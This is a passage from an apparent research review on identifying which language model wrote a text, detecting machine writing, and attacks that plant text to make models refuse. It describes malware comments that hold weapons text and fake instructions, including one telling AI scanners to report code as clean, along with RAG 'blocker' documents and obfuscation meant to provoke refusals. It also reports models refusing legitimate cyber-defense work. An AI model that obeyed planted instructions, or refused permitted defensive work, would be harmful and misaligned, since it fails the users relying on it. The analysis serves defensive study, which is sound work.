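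Later training can also replace a fingerprint. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8% (guessing would give 50%). They then trained two copies of one Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

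A model's style can therefore reveal whose text it was trained on rather than which model it was derived from, as may be the case with Olmo 3 Think.

A classifier that must choose from a fixed list of models is also wrong whenever the true model isn't on the list. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT.

### Choosing questions that separate models

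An investigator who can choose the questions needs much less text to identify a model. Pasquini and colleagues looked for questions that different models answer differently but that any one model answers consistently, whatever its system prompt and settings. They selected eight from about 50 candidates, at each step adding the question that most improved accuracy.

They trained their classifier on simulated applications built on the 42 model versions, with a range of system prompts and sampling settings. Some applications also supplied the model with documents or asked it to reason step by step. On applications with settings it had not seen, the classifier identified the model 95.3% of the time from the answers to all eight questions, and about 90% of the time from the first three alone.

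| Type of question | Number among the eight |
|---|---|
| Who made the model, or which model it is | 2 |
| Facts about its training data | 2 |
| Sensitive public questions with predictable answers | 2 |
| A plainly harmful request | 1 |
| A greeting in mixed languages | 1 |

Used alone, the harmful request was the second most effective question. Refusals meet both of the researchers' criteria, because their wording differs between models and a system prompt seldom changes them. The sensitive public questions also rely partly on safety training, which encourages careful, standard answers.

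To see how much this method depends on refusals, Pasquini and colleagues simulated a service that hides them. It replaced any reply containing a typical refusal phrase, or the name of a model or its maker, with one fixed sentence. Accuracy fell by more than half. Because the service hid refusals and names together, the test doesn't show how much each contributed. But when the researchers used questions that avoided both, accuracy returned to about its original level. Accuracy was also about 90% with thirty everyday instructions chosen at random.

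Refusals are therefore convenient but not essential evidence. In a comparison of five modified versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the version with its refusals removed had the fingerprint closest to the original's, because it still answered most of the questions in the same way. The fingerprint of a version fine-tuned on medical data was furthest from the original's, partly because its answers now named OpenAI as its developer.

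The 95.3% figure applies only when the classifier has trained on every candidate. Accuracy fell to 81.3% for models that the researchers left out of training and later added to the list of known fingerprints. In Bhardwaj and Mishra's simulated applications, LLMmap was right 74.4% of the time after ten rounds, a passive classifier 79.4%, and the two together 86.5%.

LLMmap asks every model the same questions. *FLIPS* (2026) explains that targeted methods instead use a question designed to identify one particular model. One such method, TRAP, adapts a jailbreaking technique to optimise a string of text until the target model responds with an answer chosen in advance. Other models would give that answer only by chance.

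### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, argues that a dishonest provider could recognise such distinctive questions and treat them differently. He therefore used ordinary ones. Through a large reseller, he asked 165 models for one-word answers to ten simple tasks, such as naming a random number, colour or animal, in four languages. He asked most models each of the 40 questions 30 times.

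When asked for a number between 1 and 100, the models gave answers that were far from random. Claude Sonnet 5 most often answered 47, and Llama 3.3 most often answered 53. GPT-4o mostly answered 42, 37 or 57, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time.

Here, repeating a prompt is useful, because the fingerprint is the whole distribution of answers. To compare the distributions p and q from two models, Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

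JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

With base-2 logarithms, the distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. If one model always answered 42 and another always answered 53, their distance on that question would be 1.

Averaged over all the questions, the median distance was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between different models. The method was less reliable at identifying a model's ancestry. When Bruckner assigned each model to its nearest neighbour's family, 59.5% of the assignments were correct, compared with 18.4% by chance.

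Bruckner left refusal rates out of the fingerprint because he regards them as weak evidence of a model's identity. Leaving them out also makes the result less likely to change when a service changes its safety measures.

### Checking what a vendor serves

To check a vendor's claim about which model it serves, a customer compares the service's answers with those from a trusted copy of that model, and accepts the claim if the distance between them is below a threshold. Raising the threshold accepts more false claims but rejects fewer true ones. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, both were 7.3%. With only eight of the 40 questions, or about 120 one-word answers, the error rate was 10.6%.

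These error rates would be too high to prove fraud. Suppose 50 of 1,000 services run the wrong model. A test with a 7.3% error rate would catch about 46 of them but also flag about 69 of the other 950, so roughly 60% of the flagged services would be running the right model. If a third of the services ran the wrong model, most flags would be correct. The test is therefore best for deciding which services to investigate further.

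Such an investigation might start from a finding like Bruckner's about Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model. The service's answers were at distance 0.141 from those of an open-weight Qwen model, about as close as two halves of one model's answers are to each other. Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model, and in ten pairs the providers' answers were farther apart than those of the closest 5% of pairs of different models. He presents these results as statistical anomalies, not accusations, because an update, an approved compressed version or a caching system could also change the answers.

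*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes more suspicious cases among unofficial resellers. One charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open-source model.

A dishonest provider could learn the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Bruckner expects rewording the questions to prevent this, but he has not yet tested whether fingerprints survive rewording. For black-box tests in general, *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) recommends fixing thresholds in advance, keeping some test data untouched and repeating the measurements over time.

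### Attributing chatbots and linking scams

People investigating online scams may have only a conversation to work with, and odd questions could alert the scammer. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested whether ordinary conversation is enough to identify the model. A "detective" model chatted with simulated agents about subjects such as customer support and negotiation. The agents used six fully trained models and 40 system prompts. A classifier using word choice, punctuation and message length identified the underlying model 98% of the time after a few turns.

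This result doesn't carry over directly to real scams. Scammers don't reveal which model they use, if any, so nobody can check the classifier's predictions. White and colleagues therefore asked instead whether two conversations came from the same source. They trained a second model to compare conversations and tried it on messages from suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp.

On the raw messages, the AUROC was 0.96, but much of this came from scammers reusing the same text. After the researchers removed the repeated messages, it fell to 0.81. At that score, a pair from the same account scores higher than a pair from different accounts about four times in five. This could help investigators group cases, but it is weak evidence that two particular scams are connected. The similarity might also come from a person's habits or script instead of a model.

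Identification improves with more conversations. In simulated tests with unfamiliar system prompts, the AUROC rose from 0.77 with one pair of conversations to 0.94 with 50 conversations per agent. Investigators are more likely to have that many conversations when auditing a busy public service than when tracing a scammer.

### Refusal vectors as evidence of ancestry

These methods all work without safety training, but Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use its effects as the fingerprint. They compute a refusal direction at each of a model's middle layers and average these directions into one vector. To test ancestry, they compare two models' vectors by cosine similarity.

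Xu and Sheng collected 76 derivatives of models from six known families and assigned each to the family with the most similar vector. All 76 assignments were correct. They also measured how much different changes affected the vector.

| Change to the model | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Storing the weights at lower precision | 0.97–0.99 |
| Adding a small trained component (an adapter) | 0.80–0.96 |
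| Fine-tuning | 0.68–0.93 |
| Merging with another model | 0.67–0.79 |
| Training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 0.53–0.63 |
| Breaking the safety training | 0.47 and 0.50 |
| Pruning (removing many of the weights) | 0.29–0.34 |
| None: independently trained models | −0.02 to 0.03 |

The figures for pruning and for training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs come from comparisons with four other derivatives of the same Llama model. The 76 derivatives included only the four mildest kinds of change (the first four rows), so the perfect score doesn't apply to the others. Each derivative was also matched against six families that always included the right one.

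The results show that refusal vectors can reveal a model's ancestry, but they don't show that safety training makes this possible. Two existing methods, HuRef and REEF, also scored 100% on a smaller set of 48 derivatives. HuRef uses patterns in the weights and REEF compares activations, so neither depends on refusals. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a model's random starting weights give it preferences for certain tokens, which remain detectable throughout training and can therefore mark its ancestry even before training begins.

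The near-zero similarity between unrelated models is also weaker evidence than it seems. In d dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically differs from zero by only about 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.016, in line with the values Xu and Sheng found.

Independently trained models start from different random weights, so the hundredth number in one model's activations has no particular connection to the hundredth in another's. Two models could represent refusal in much the same way and still have refusal vectors nearly at right angles. We should expect the same for almost any other distinction, such as between questions about cooking and questions about law.

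As a control, researchers could compute a cooking-and-law vector for each model and test whether it identifies families just as well. If it did, the refusal vector's success would have little to do with refusal. Xu and Sheng report no such comparison. They also don't explain how they compare models whose vectors have different lengths, although length alone could rule out some families.

Xu and Sheng argue that a drop in similarity to about 0.5 can reveal that someone has tampered with a model's safety training. They present this as their method's advantage over HuRef and REEF, and do not claim better accuracy. But pruning lowered the similarity further, and training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs lowered it almost as much, so a low score does not point specifically to tampering. The evidence also comes from only two altered models, both versions of Llama 3. The Llama models on the paper's list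 of originals are Llama 3.1, so the difference between generations may account for some of the drop.

Repeating a model's safety training might also make the method fail. In the Olmo 3 study described earlier, the refusal directions of the base and finished models had a similarity of only 0.155, and Xu and Sheng suggest treating anything below 0.2 as unrelated. The directions in the Olmo study were calculated differently, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they are a reason to test the method on models that share a base model and went through separate post-training.

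### Who benefits from identification

White-box tests give the strongest evidence that a model was copied, but they require the suspected copy's weights. A regulator might be able to demand them, but a company that suspects a competitor usually can't. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* found that white-box methods designed for text models were much less able to identify models that also handle other kinds of input, such as images. Customers checking a vendor need only ordinary access to the service and a trusted copy of the model for comparison.

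The same techniques can help an attacker choose a method. Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated this on a chat application they ran themselves. LLMmap identified the underlying open-weight model from eight questions. The researchers then used their own copy of the model to prepare text, which they hid in a simulated web page. When the application retrieved the page, the text made it promote a fictitious cryptocurrency. The researchers did most of the work on their copy, so the application's owner had little chance to notice it.

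This was a single demonstration, and it didn't include an attack prepared without knowing the model, so it can't show how much the identification helped. Bruckner thinks fingerprinting offers attackers little because it reveals nothing about a model's internals. This argument is less convincing for open-weight models, because an attacker who identifies the model can download its weights. With a closed model, the attacker learns only which service to practise attacks on.

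An attacker may not need to identify the exact model. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transfer better between models that represent text similarly, so an attacker might do nearly as well with a closely related model. When a company announces which model it uses, an attacker learns nothing new from fingerprinting, but customers can still use it to check whether the announcement is true.

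## Telling machine-written text from human text

Teachers, editors and moderators often need to know only whether a model wrote a text, not which model. A detector gives each text a score and flags it as machine-written if the score passes a threshold.

### Two error rates and a base rate

The true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags. Lowering the score threshold for flagging a text raises both. The AUROC is the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one, and it averages performance over all thresholds. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC but do badly at the strict thresholds needed to accuse someone of using a model.

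As with the vendor checks described earlier, even a good detector can wrongly flag many people's work when few of the texts are machine-written. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025) introduced a detector called DivEye. On RAID, a large public test collection, it caught 93.6% of machine texts while flagging 5% of human ones. Suppose a university runs it on 2,000 essays, 100 of them written by models. At those rates, it would flag about 94 of the machine-written essays and 95 of the 1,900 human ones. It would classify about 95% of all the essays correctly, but about half of those it flagged would be students' own work.

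Detectors misclassify some writers' work more often than others'. DivEye was right 82% of the time on English essays by native speakers of German and Spanish, and was least accurate on beginners' essays. Two older detectors were right 68% and 72% of the time. DivEye was right 99.5% of the time on clauses from American contracts, so formal prose doesn't necessarily cause errors.

### Trained and zero-shot detectors

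A detector trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing tends to work well on similar text but can fail badly on anything else. *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024) tested one trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions. Its AUROC was 99.8% on more answers of that kind but 24.1% on stories by Claude 3 Opus. An AUROC below 50% means that the detector usually rated the human stories as more machine-like than Claude's.

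A zero-shot detector has no such training. It runs an existing language model over the text and calculates a statistic, often from each token's surprisal:

S(x_t) = −log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

Surprisal, the negative natural log of a token's probability, is 0.69 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for one with a probability of 0.01. Chat models mostly choose likely tokens, so the surprisal of their text tends to be low and steady, while people's writing has more sudden jumps.

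DivEye calculates nine statistics from these values, including their average, their spread and how abruptly they change. It then trains a small classifier on the nine statistics, so it combines the two approaches. It performs poorly on very short texts. On one varied test, its AUROC was 0.62 with 10 tokens and 0.88 with 256.

### Text that scores too well

Preference training may leave a more specific clue in machine-written text, which is an unusually high score from a reward model. Developers often train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then train the chat model to earn high scores from it. Lee and colleagues found that chat models' text can score higher than human writing, and compare this to a Go program that surpasses human experts by training to win. People don't usually write to earn high reward-model scores, so an unusually high score suggests that a machine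 wrote the text.

The first test used a public reward model without modification. It distinguished GPT-4's short stories from human ones with an AUROC of 92.8%. Across stories, news and biomedical answers, however, its AUROC averaged 79.0%, and at a false positive rate of 1% it detected only 16.7% of GPT-4's texts.

The researchers then trained the detector to score ChatGPT's answers above human ones, with partly rewritten human answers in between. They also penalised it for changing its scores on older preference data, to keep it from overfitting to ChatGPT's writing. The AUROC rose to 97.9%, and the detector caught 77.0% of GPT-4's texts at the same false positive rate.

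Preference training may not explain this success. The improved detector also recognised text from a version of OLMo trained with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, with AUROCs of 94% to 99%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model indirectly learns people's preferences by imitating good replies. But they trained their detector on ChatGPT's answers, so it may simply recognise the way chatbots write.

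Not all reward models give machine text higher scores than human text. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, tested two that are competitive at predicting preferences. On text from four chat models, their AUROCs were 50.6% and 46.2%, close to the 50% that guessing would give.

### Calculating the reward from two models

Liu and colleagues' own method doesn't need a separate reward model. It starts from the ideal result of preference training, given earlier, in which a reply's probability is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

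r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The detector has no prompt to work with, so Z is the same for every text. Liu and colleagues drop it, along with the scaling factor β, which leaves

r(y) = Σ_i log [ π(y_i | y_<i) / π_ref(y_i | y_<i) ]

Here π is an instruction-tuned model, π_ref is its base model, y_i is the i-th token and y_<i is everything before it. A text scores highly if post-training made its words more likely. In an invented example, the tuned model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and the base model gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25. The ratios are 5, 2 and 2, so the score is log 20, or about 3.0.

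The researchers tested the method on DetectRL, a collection of texts from four 2023 models. The averages in the table combine AUROC and F1, a measure that balances missed machine texts against false alarms.

| Method | Models used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | Llama-3.2-1B pair | 91.8% |
| Implicit reward | Gemma-2-2B pair | 77.1% |
| Implicit reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B pair | 69.7% |
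| Binoculars (an older zero-shot method) | Llama-3.2-1B pair | 87.7% |
| ReMoDetect | its own reward model | 85.9% |

Whether the method beats ReMoDetect depends on the pair of models used, and with a bad choice it does much worse than ReMoDetect. Pairs of larger or newer models were not reliably better. Because the score is a sum over tokens, the best threshold also changes with the length of the text.

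The score is a reward only in a loose sense. Its derivation treats the tuned model as the ideal product of preference training, but the ratio reflects all of the model's post-training.

### Are base models harder to detect?

If post-training makes text recognisable, text from base models should be harder to detect. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, Xu and Zubiaga (2025) compared three versions of Llama-7B: the base model, a fine-tuned version, and a version trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model. They trained the question-answering versions themselves and used public versions for instruction following. The table gives AUROCs for Fast-DetectGPT, a zero-shot detector, and GPTZero, a commercial trained detector.

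| Task | Detector | Base | Fine-tuned | With RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions | GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Answering questions | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Answering questions | GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Xu and Zubiaga conclude that RLHF makes text longer, more repetitive and easier to detect, but their results support the claim about detection for only one of the two tasks. When the models answered questions, Fast-DetectGPT did worse after each training stage, and GPTZero did about as well at the end as at the start.

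Even the result for instructions is uncertain. Each test used only 100 machine texts and 100 human ones, and the human texts were expert answers to biomedical questions, so the detectors may have been responding to the subject. The base model's replies were also very short. Fine-tuning tripled their average length, and both detectors generally did better on longer text.

Basani and Chen ran a more controlled comparison with eight versions of Olmo 3 7B. DivEye correctly classified 97.33% of the base model's texts and all the texts from versions with preference training or written reasoning. They conclude that post-training consistently makes text easier to detect, but the gap is only 2.67 percentage points, which a few unusual texts could account for.

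Commercial detectors show a far bigger gap between finished and base models. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had both kinds of model continue the same essays, stories, news articles, abstracts and opinion pieces. They kept only continuations of similar length. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the finished models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

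Part of the difference in detection rates arose because the finished models received chat instructions while the base models received plain text. When three pairs of models got identical prompts, the gap was still between 31 and 90 points. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern. The detector Pangram gave text from the Llama-3-8B base model a 98.8% probability of being human, compared with 17.1% for the instruction-tuned version.

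*SPADE* (2026) reports a gap between these extremes for another detector, whose average AUROC on RAID was 94.4% for instruction-tuned models and 77.6% for base models.

These results are compatible if detectors mostly recognise the kinds of text they were trained on. DivEye's classifier was trained on text from all eight Olmo versions, including the base model. Pangram and GPTZero were probably trained on much more text from finished chatbots, since those are what students and spammers use. Base-model text does differ from human writing, but a detector may need to be trained on examples of it to detect the difference.

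Anand and colleagues also looked for the chatbot style inside the models. They subtracted a base model's average activations from the finished model's, then used directional ablation to remove the resulting direction while the finished model wrote. Pangram's detection rate fell by at least 73 percentage points for seven of the 11 models, but by only about six points for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Removing random directions barely changed the rate in the four models where they tried it. Removing the chatbot direction also made the text somewhat less fluent and relevant, so that direction affects more than style.

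### Paraphrase, style instructions and newer models

Rewriting machine-written text weakens detectors but doesn't defeat them. When another model paraphrased text from Claude 3 Opus, ReMoDetect's AUROC fell from 98.6% to 91.1% and Fast-DetectGPT's fell from 92.6% to 81.6%. On RAID, DivEye detected 74.4% of paraphrased texts and 67.1% of texts with synonyms swapped in, compared with its usual 93.6%.

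Human text can be harder to tell from machine text after a model has polished it. Liu and colleagues found that their method's AUROC dropped to 85.4% when a model had polished the human texts. A detector may therefore have more trouble distinguishing a student who asked a chatbot to tidy up an essay from one who asked it to write the essay.

Telling a model to write unpredictably seems to help its text evade detection less than one might expect. Basani and Chen instructed GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to avoid clichés and use surprising language, and the DivEye detector still identified 92.4% and 90.8% of the resulting texts, respectively. Those figures cover only machine-written texts, so they don't show how many human-written texts DivEye would have misclassified at the same threshold.

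Further training changes style more thoroughly than an instruction does. *When Detection Fails* (2025), a study of social media posts, reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on such posts cut a specially trained detector's accuracy by nearly 30 points. In the same study, people correctly classified 61.2% of tweets when the machine-written ones came from an ordinary model and 53.9% when they came from a fine-tuned one.

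All these tests used models that are now old. DetectRL's texts date from 2023, and the commercial models in Basani and Chen's tests include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3. The detection rates may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026, whose writing patterns may differ as much as their refusals do.

### Refusals left in published text

The crudest method is to search for phrases like "As an AI language model" or "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". People rarely write these themselves except to quote a chatbot or make a joke, so finding one in a product description or social media post strongly suggests that somebody pasted in a chatbot's reply without reading it, or that software posted it automatically.

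Searching for stock phrases identifies machine-written text only if the model refused or added a disclaimer and nobody deleted it. The search misses nearly all other machine-written text, so the absence of such a phrase is almost no evidence of who wrote a text. Counts over time are also hard to interpret. Newer models use the old stock phrases less, so a search could find fewer matches even while the amount of machine-written text grew.

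### What safety data contributes

Leftover refusals are the only clue here that clearly points to safety training. The other detectors work on essays, news and abstracts, where a model seldom has anything to refuse, so their success is evidence about post-training in general, including preference training. Anand and colleagues say their comparison can't separate the effects of safety policies from those of instruction data, preference objectives or formatting conventions.

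Safety training could still contribute indirectly. Some reward models are trained on comparisons of both harmlessness and helpfulness, so a cautious tone might raise the score that ReMoDetect measures. None of these studies tests this by varying only the safety data.

Researchers could test whether safety training affects detection by using the two versions of Olmo 3 proposed earlier, one trained with safety examples and one without. They would set a detector's threshold on human text, then compare how often it flags text from each version on neutral and sensitive subjects. Any difference would most likely appear on sensitive subjects, where safety training adds more warnings and careful phrasing.

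## Refusals and hedges triggered on purpose

The refusals discussed so far were responses to the user's own request. But a model also reads text that other people wrote, such as web pages, emails and computer code. Someone who can predict what text makes a model refuse can plant that text there.

### What an induced refusal is

In an induced refusal, a third party places content where a model will read it, to make the model refuse its user's request. Suppose an employee asks a model to check a downloaded program for malware. If the program's author has hidden text in the file that asks for help with a weapon, the model might decline the whole task. An induced hedge works the same way, except that the user gets an answer too guarded to be useful.

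Jailbreakers want an answer that the model would normally withhold, whereas attackers who induce a refusal want to keep someone else from getting an answer they should have.

Deliberately triggering a refusal is an attack on availability. A person chatting with a model can usually rephrase the question, so one wrong refusal does little harm. The harm is greater when software uses the model automatically, for example to scan thousands of files a day, and nobody sees the refusal.

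The attacker has to predict which content will make the model refuse, but not how the model will word the refusal. So a model that varies the wording of its refusals can be just as exposed as one that always gives the same apology.

To find out whether planted text works, researchers need two refusal rates for the same task:

effect = P(refusal with the planted text) − P(refusal without it)

If a model refuses 40% of requests to analyse files with planted text and 34% when the text is absent, the text accounts for only six percentage points of the refusal rate. The rate without the text matters a great deal in computer security, where models often refuse legitimate work anyway.

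### Weapons text in malware

In June 2026, attackers used this idea in malicious software packages. Programmers download ready-made code from public collections such as npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python, and attackers try to hide malware in these collections. On 12 June, Ferreira (2026) reported in *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* that a campaign called Hades was adding text about weapons to its code.

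*Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a technical analysis of one of the files. The file began with a long comment (text the computer skips when it runs the program) containing fake system instructions and material likely to break an AI provider's rules. The malware came after the comment, so a scanner that passed the start of the file to a language model would show the model the decoy first.

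According to the analysis, this could make a poorly designed scanner refuse, become confused or reach a verdict before getting to the malware. But the analysis calls the trick "not a magical bypass", because detection methods that don't use a language model still work. Ferreira's headline makes the stronger claim that scanners skip the malware.

SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports 473 affected package files across npm and PyPI since 1 June. That total includes related attacks, so it overstates the size of this campaign and doesn't show how many files contained weapons text.

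The second case came to light in late August. The security company ESET found a similar comment, a request for help building a nuclear weapon, in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used against a target in Ukraine. The comment had no effect when the script ran. The script was meant to download and install MATCHBOIL, which the group uses to deliver further malware. According to *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026), the group typically targets transport and energy organisations.

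ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and thinks the group expected that the target's defences might include an AI system. In other recent attacks, the group's malware checked whether well-known analysis tools were running on the computer, which supports this reading.

Both cases document attempts to interfere with AI analysis, but neither establishes that an attempt worked. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reports identify no AI model or security product that the UAC-0099 comment defeated. An attacker can add a comment in seconds, so its presence suggests that someone thought it might work, but not that they had tested it.

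Even if the June campaign had succeeded, it would have been hard to tell whether safety training was the cause. Its comment combined fake instructions with text about weapons, and ESET notes that another security company found a prompt in the same campaign that told models to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. A model that obeyed this prompt would have failed because it followed instructions from an untrusted source, which can happen without safety training.

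### How common these attempts are

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), from Cisco's security research group Talos, is the widest survey of such malware. It covers 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. All contained text in ordinary language meant to influence AI systems that analysed them.

The earliest family used a two-line comment to reassure AI systems rather than to trigger a refusal. The comment said that the script was harmless and only generated prime numbers, although the script contained no code for doing so. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four authors. Attackers evidently copy these tricks from one another, with or without evidence that they work.

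In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs, and typical ones did worse. The 35% figure covers every kind of planted text, including false assurances, so it does not measure how often refusal triggers alone succeed. Still, that rate would be useful to an attacker who sends out many files and needs only a few to get through.

ESET describes another way to stop an AI scanner, which relies on neither refusals nor obedience. The main file of one npm package repeated a flattering phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window before it reached the malicious part. Only some of these attacks therefore depend on safety training.

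### Blocking a service through its safeguards

Researchers had studied attacks on availability before these cases. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and Mao attacked the separate classifiers that many services use to block unsafe requests. They searched for short, harmless-looking strings that made a classifier label any request containing them as unsafe. An attacker could add such a string to the standard text that an application attaches to every user's message, for example by tampering with the software.

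Strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3, one of these classifiers, block over 97% of users' requests. The result shows how badly a safeguard's false positives can be exploited, but the model is now two years old, and the attacker first had to get the string into the user's prompt. It is also weak evidence about the refusal habits of chat models, because a separate classifier blocked the requests.

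Systems that look up documents are easier to attack. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches a collection for documents related to the user's question and gives the best matches to the model along with the question. If outsiders can add to the collection, as with a public wiki or product reviews, an attacker can add a document designed to stop the model from answering.

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov demonstrated this in *Machine Against the RAG* (2024). They called it jamming, and found that a single "blocker" document could stop a system from answering a chosen question. Such a document has to do two things, so its chance of success is

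P(no answer) = P(the search finds the document) × P(the model declines, given the document)

With illustrative probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the attack would succeed 54% of the time. The attacker did not need to know which model the system used. The optimised documents contained no instructions to the model, so a filter that looks only for suspicious commands could miss them.

Some jammed systems replied that they lacked the information, and others replied that the answer would be unsafe. Only the second reply looks like a product of safety training. The attacker also exploits models' habit of admitting they can't find an answer, which developers want when the documents really are unhelpful.

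A 2026 variant of the attack uses documents that make the system hedge instead of refusing. The user gets a fluent reply that gives no definite answer. This variant may be harder to notice than one that causes refusals. Software can count refusals, but a vague answer looks much like the careful one a model might properly give to a difficult question. To detect the attack, the operator would need to know how definite the answer should have been.

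### Protecting code by provoking refusals

A company could use the same trick defensively, to stop competitors from using a model to work out how its software operates. *Acoda* (Rao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changes to a program could make models refuse to analyse it or analyse it incorrectly, while the program still ran exactly as before.

In a pilot, researchers added an example of a known security flaw to ten Python programs, in a section of code that would never run. They asked two small code models to analyse each program three times. Each model refused in some of its 30 replies, but in fewer than half.

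The researchers then built a system that searched for more effective changes. It could choose from eight changes, including alarming comments, variable names that suggested weapons or violence, and misleading summaries. The system tried the altered programs on three small models, kept the versions that defeated the models most often, combined their changes and repeated the process. Each final version contained three changes. The table shows how often the models refused to analyse 100 programs.

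| Model | Changes chosen at random | Changes chosen by the search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder (6.7B) | 26% | 70% |
| CodeLlama (7B) | 21% | 84% |
| CodeGemma (7B) | 0% | 0% |

The search worked very well against two of the models but not at all against the third, CodeGemma. Rao and colleagues attribute this to CodeGemma's weaker safety training, which they infer partly from a lack of detail about safety in its developer's technical report. That is thin evidence. However, a later general-purpose Gemma model did refuse often.

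These models had also guided the search, so the results for other models are more informative. GPT-4o refused in over 40% of cases, although the researchers had not used it to choose the changes. A larger DeepSeek model, however, identified an inserted security flaw as irrelevant and removed it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its refusal rate may not hold for current models.

It is also unclear how many of these refusals came from safety training. The block added in the pilot included a direct order not to analyse the code. Every final version included an alarming comment, and the paper's example includes an instruction to stop and return a fixed sentence. A model that obeyed such orders would appear to have refused. The researchers also counted a reply as a refusal if it expressed difficulty with the task, which can happen for reasons unrelated to safety. Testing a version with the alarming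 content but no orders would separate these effects.

### Weapons text and real malware

*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) came closer to testing the trick in the malware cases. The study was mainly about whether misleading names in a program would fool Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, but some of the tests measured refusals.

| Material and request | Runs | Refusals |
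|---|---|---|
| Readable program with added text about weapons | 1 | 0 |
| Readable program with malware-like functions | 3 | 3 |
| Scrambled harmless program with misleading names | 5 | 0 |
| Same program, request worded as a practical task | 5 | 1 |
| Same program, request worded as security work | 5 | 5 |

The weapons text had no effect. In all seven exploratory tests with inactive text of various kinds, Claude identified the additions as unused code or as an attempt to manipulate it. But it refused when the program contained functions that did what malware does, such as assembling stolen passwords. A smaller Claude model, Haiku 4.5, also refused when given these functions in all three of its runs. Threatening names alone did not trigger refusals. When a function had a name suggesting password theft but only calculated a distance, Claude treated it as an ordinary calculation with an odd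 name.

This suggests that Claude was judging what the code did, which would make it hard to stop with a decoy comment. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the weapons text was tested by itself only once, in a coding tool that let Claude open files and run commands, while the three refusals of malware-like functions came from a plain interface without tools. In the earlier exploratory run with tools, Claude refused those functions only in part.

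The scoring might also inflate the refusal counts. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of several terms, including "malware" and "compromised", and a model that analysed malicious code successfully would probably use those words. Guzmán Lorenzo checked ten of the 192 replies by hand and agreed with the program every time, which is reassuring, but ten is a small sample.

If the results hold, the weapons comment gives attackers no added benefit, but the malware itself might make the model refuse. When Guzmán Lorenzo scrambled the malware-like functions, however, Claude treated the task as an investigation and fully decoded them. That was a single run, but real malware is often scrambled, so results from readable code may not predict what a scanner will do.

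The last row of the table is the most worrying for defenders. Claude refused in all five runs when the request presented the task as security work, even though the program was harmless.

### Defenders whose requests resemble attacks

A much larger study found the same problem in older models. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. All the prompts came from defenders authorized to do the work. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

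The models refused 291 of the defenders' requests, or 12.2%, counting vague, generic help as a refusal. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%.

The models refused some of the most important work most often. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

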